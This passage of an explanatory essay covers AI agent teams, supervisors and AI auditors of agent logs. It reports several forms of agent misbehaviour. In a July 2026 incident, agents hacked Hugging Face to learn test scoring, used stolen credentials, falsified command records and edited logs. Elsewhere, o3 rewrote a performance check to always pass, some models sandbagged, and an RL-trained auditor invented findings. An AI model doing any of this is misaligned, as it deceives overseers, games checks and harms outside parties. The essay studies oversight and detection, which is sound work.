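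The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged over the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the difference to 18 points, adjusting for whether anyone had seen the harm brought it to 17, and adjusting for whether anyone had tried to fix it brought it to 4. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the difference, and most of that comes from the last one.

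That percentage should be treated with some caution because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but not the behaviours. Something else could have made an agent both more likely to attempt a fix and more likely to write a good program. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. On the news task, the same calculation accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. Agents there seldom noticed any harm, so they had little to fix or ignore.

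In one of Shen and colleagues' news runs, a divided task went wrong without anyone choosing the bad outcome. One agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they looked like misinformation. Of the 50 recommended articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% in the single agent's version. A manager who read only the documentation would have had no reason to object.

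### Why chat and mutual review were unreliable

Srinivasan and colleagues tried a range of changes to the team. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over the unchanged team, in percentage points, for the changes they analysed most closely.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
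| Named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and named lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

(The effects of group chat on sepsis and of the lead on news could be due to chance.)

The group chat let all nine agents raise problems and settle disputes. On the sepsis task, it closed most of the gap for teams of Mythos Preview agents but none of it for teams of Opus 4.6 agents. Agents can report failures in a chat, but having one doesn't make any agent responsible for running the program to find them. Where chat helped, the improvement mostly came with more testing and fixing, so some teams seem to have used the chat to take on this work even though nobody had assigned it.

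Review was even less dependable. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the project manager review everyone. None reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Each reviewer still approved one coder's part at a time, and a part can be sound even if the finished program sends sick patients home.

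Transcripts from the earlier study suggest that many reviews were also shallow. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent whose own algorithm was more balanced approved a plan that favoured misinformation. In simulated consulting firms, agents that raised ethical concerns got no response, and their colleagues left them out of later emails.

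### Does a duty matter more than a rank?

The project manager told one of the eight coders, the safety lead, that it was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, whoever had written it. The safety document listed the safety requirements. The project manager wrote it before dividing the work and gave it to every coder. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or fixed the program, so it probably made them more cautious within their own parts. That would explain why the safety lead and the document worked best together.

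On the sepsis task, an agent's assigned duty mattered more than its rank. Two arrangements gave the project manager, already the team's highest-ranking agent, more safety work, either reviewing every part or ruling on every concern that coders escalated. Neither reliably helped. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, which suggests that the duty has to belong to one agent.

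The researchers found similar evidence in a consulting task, where they compared a flat team of eleven agents with a team of twelve in which a partner delegated work through four managers. With Opus 4.7 and instructions that stressed business results, the flat team's proposals scored 0.81 points below a single consultant's on a seven-point ethics scale, and the team with managers scored 0.95 below. Some scores were missing, and which team ranked higher depended on how the researchers handled the missing scores, so the managers made no clear difference. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the team's score above the single consultant's.

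But the comparison between duty and rank isn't entirely fair, because the project manager could read files and run programs but not edit code, whereas the lead could fix whatever it found. An escalation rule also does nothing until a coder notices a problem. A cleaner test would give the project manager the lead's exact instructions and the tools to carry them out. The news results are another reason for doubt, since the lead alone achieved almost nothing there.

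Seymour Cash is also a counterexample. It had a rank and a named duty, as Cursor's judge did, but still approved about 89% of the requests. Running on the workers' model can't fully explain this, because the successful safety leads did too. The difference may be that a single agent with the safety leads' model already did well on the sepsis task. The team lost that judgement by dividing the work, so one agent that saw the whole program could restore it. Claudius, by contrast, had been too generous when it worked alone, and a second copy of the same model was generous too.

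The two supervisors also had different evidence. A safety lead could run the program on 400 patient records with known diagnoses and count the missed cases, without relying on what the coders said about their work. Cash mostly had Claudius's requests to go on, and Anthropic describes no independent information that Cash could check them against. The agents Andon Labs used to monitor its shops had a similar problem. To save money, they read only short stretches of messages, so they often couldn't tell whether a shopkeeper was telling the truth.

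Before adding a supervisor, a builder can check for this by giving the whole job to one agent. If that agent does the job well and the team doesn't, a supervisor running the same model has a good chance of helping. If the agent makes the same mistakes as the team, the supervisor needs something the workers lack, such as the employee's knowledge of the onion law.

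## AI readers between agent logs and human investigators

The supervisors in those teams could step in before the work was finished, but investigators start afterwards. AI agents can leave behind so much text that people need other agents to read it for them.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how their tests were scored.

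Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about how much the researchers relied on AI readers.

### More text than three people could read

OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Most of the message board entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. The entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files when put back together.

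Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to finish them.

The messages were short and cryptic. One read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because the flaw it had to exploit produced output that the rest of the program never used. A person could hardly have worked that out without reading the agent's transcript.

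The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers reading the message board and repeating analyses. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the researchers' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

### How the AI readers sorted the record

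The AI readers went through all the transcripts twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each stretch of text, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up some of the transcripts, and wrote a report for the researchers.

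These agents often ran large trees of subagents, so a finding could pass through several summaries before a person saw it, and each summary might drop a detail. The AI layer filtered and summarised, as the reviewer did in the lending example, but the people reading its summaries had no practical way to read the underlying record themselves.

Even the reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had little time for the final results of three of the twelve searches, including one on how agents evaded automated security checks.

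### What the AI readers got wrong

One AI reader left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed agents that had falsified records of their own commands. A later search for this behaviour found it in 96 transcripts, about 7%, but still missed a case the researchers knew about.

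Some of the AI readers' errors were errors of judgement. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it a harmless diagnostic. The reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked another reader to look again, and it made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

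METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could reflect shared blind spots, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model. The researchers saw no clear sign that an AI reader had lied to them, but they doubted they would have noticed.

They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. But no such person could have finished in six days, so removing the AI layer would have left most of the record unread.

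### What people checked and how sure they were

The researchers read many messages themselves, along with passages from the transcripts, most of which AI readers had chosen. For some incidents in the published account, nobody had read enough of the transcript to confirm what happened.

They checked a few results more rigorously. Most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time, so an AI-built program estimated when each one took place. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. In a larger test, each of about 139,000 known times was hidden and estimated from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

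On the second visit, an AI reader found a more serious problem by sampling. It took 100 random messages and searched for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and it could trace only three of those to the roughly 285 transcripts available at the time. A more careful search by OpenAI traced six, so the reader had missed half of those it could have found. But it was right that many relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI estimated that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

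When the researchers repeated the test on the larger set, the reader identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one failure in 100 gives a share of at least 95.3% under the usual 95% confidence calculation.

METR stands by its main conclusions but calls its answers preliminary. It is less confident in them than it would be for an incident small enough to investigate by hand, and it did not quantify its confidence in the investigation as a whole.

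That caution matters most for findings that something did not happen. Anyone can open a transcript to confirm that an agent wrote a particular sentence. But the finding that no agent tried to alert a human depends on an AI search of every transcript, and how often that search misses such attempts is unknown.

### Testing AI auditors on labelled logs

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) built on METR's warnings by measuring how well models detect misbehaviour in agents' logs. They used logs that METR had published in 2025, in which people had already labelled the misbehaviour, and added a second set of logs showing risky behaviour by agents working for real users. The auditors included GPT-5, which METR had tested before, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

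At a false alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score), and the best auditors caught 71–81% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability), according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*.

In one log that every auditor flagged, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that measured its performance so that it always passed. It had also described the change in its reasoning, which made the auditors' job easier.

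The sandbagging figure is less informative about real agents because the logs typically came from models that had been told to sabotage the task, and those instructions were then edited out of their reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different signs in its logs.

Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Anyone who upgrades an AI reader should check for refusals, because a log the reader won't label has not been reviewed.

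### Counting misbehaviour is easier than finding every case

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%. With a catch rate of 98%, that ratio would arise if about one log in 30 contained misbehaviour. If only one in 1,000 did, people would have to dismiss about 51 false alarms for each real catch.

METR's investigation has examples from both ends of this range. Agents commonly took part in the attack, so a 5% false alarm rate among the 500 or so that stayed out of it would have produced only about 25 false alarms, against 700 real cases. Agents very rarely thought about alerting a human, and the search for such thoughts returned ten hits, of which between four and seven were wrong.

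Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Known error rates can be subtracted from a total even when nobody can tell which individual verdicts are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If an auditor with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of logs, the true share of logs that should be flagged is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. This works only if the error rates measured on labelled logs also hold for the new ones. If the false alarm rate were really 7%, the true share would be about 1.4%.

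Hall and Thompson want a science of how models oversee other models. OpenTools' priorities are fewer false alarms, clearer accountability and research on whether models favour models like themselves.

Training an AI auditor can reduce false alarms or create them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor for investigations that turned up worrying behaviour or detected behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then switched to having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and planted nothing in half of the models the auditor investigated during training. False alarms stayed very low, and a small model became about as good an auditor as a much larger one.

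Accountability is harder to fix, because METR is responsible for findings that rest largely on text nobody there has read. A model might also favour another model from the same company, and Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether it can audit one faithfully. Using an outside model would be the obvious precaution, but to do that, OpenAI would presumably have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

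### How many harmless items a person should reread

An investigator who can't read everything can still reread a random sample of what the AI reader marked harmless. If a share p of those items are really misses, the chance that n random items include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the share is below p, the investigator needs a sample with no misses that is large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

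n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, that is about 3 ÷ p.

| Share of misses to rule out | Items to reread if none is a miss | Items to reread if one is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how many items the AI reader passed, unless the sample is a large part of them. Ruling out a 1% share takes about 300 items whether the reader passed 10,000 or ten million.

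However, this is the share of passed items that are faulty, which can be tiny even when the miss rate is high. Suppose an AI reader sorts 10,000 transcripts and flags 200, of which 100 contain misbehaviour. A person reads 299 of the other 9,800 and finds no misbehaviour. Up to 98 misses could remain, so the AI reader may have caught only 100 of 198 cases, a miss rate of 49%. To show that the miss rate is no higher than about 10%, the person would have to read about 2,200 of those transcripts without finding a miss.

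Rereading 299 transcripts as long as METR's, at one million tokens each, would take one person about seven years. Rereading 299 passages of 2,000 words would take about 40 hours. But METR found short extracts hard to interpret without their context, and some misbehaviour only becomes visible across several passages.

The calculation also assumes that the person recognises every miss on rereading. If they notice only half, they must reread 598 items instead of 299. They may notice even fewer of the hard-to-spot errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect from trained agents, partly because those errors may not resemble human ones. As with the nurses, it would help to hide the first reader's verdict until the person has decided.

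People can find more misses per hour by starting with the most suspicious items. In Anthropic's experiment on its own pre-release audit, an automated auditor identified only one of three models built to commit sabotage. A person caught the other two by rereading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. The scores were more useful than the auditor's report. But a sample chosen this way can't establish an upper limit on misses among the low-scoring items, so an investigator would also need to reread some items at random.

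### Records that agents can falsify

Rereading the original logs helps only if they are accurate. Some agents in the July incident learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out more convincing forgeries.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this problem with an economic model of enforcement. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance what the auditor will sample. If agents can erase the evidence, the developer has to either reduce what they gain by breaking the rules, for instance by giving them credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. Under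 stricter auditing, the violations that still occur are better hidden, so a clean sample would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

In July, agents often edited the log files they could reach, but OpenAI had taken the ordinary precaution of recording the transcripts by a separate mechanism, so the edits did not affect what the investigators read.
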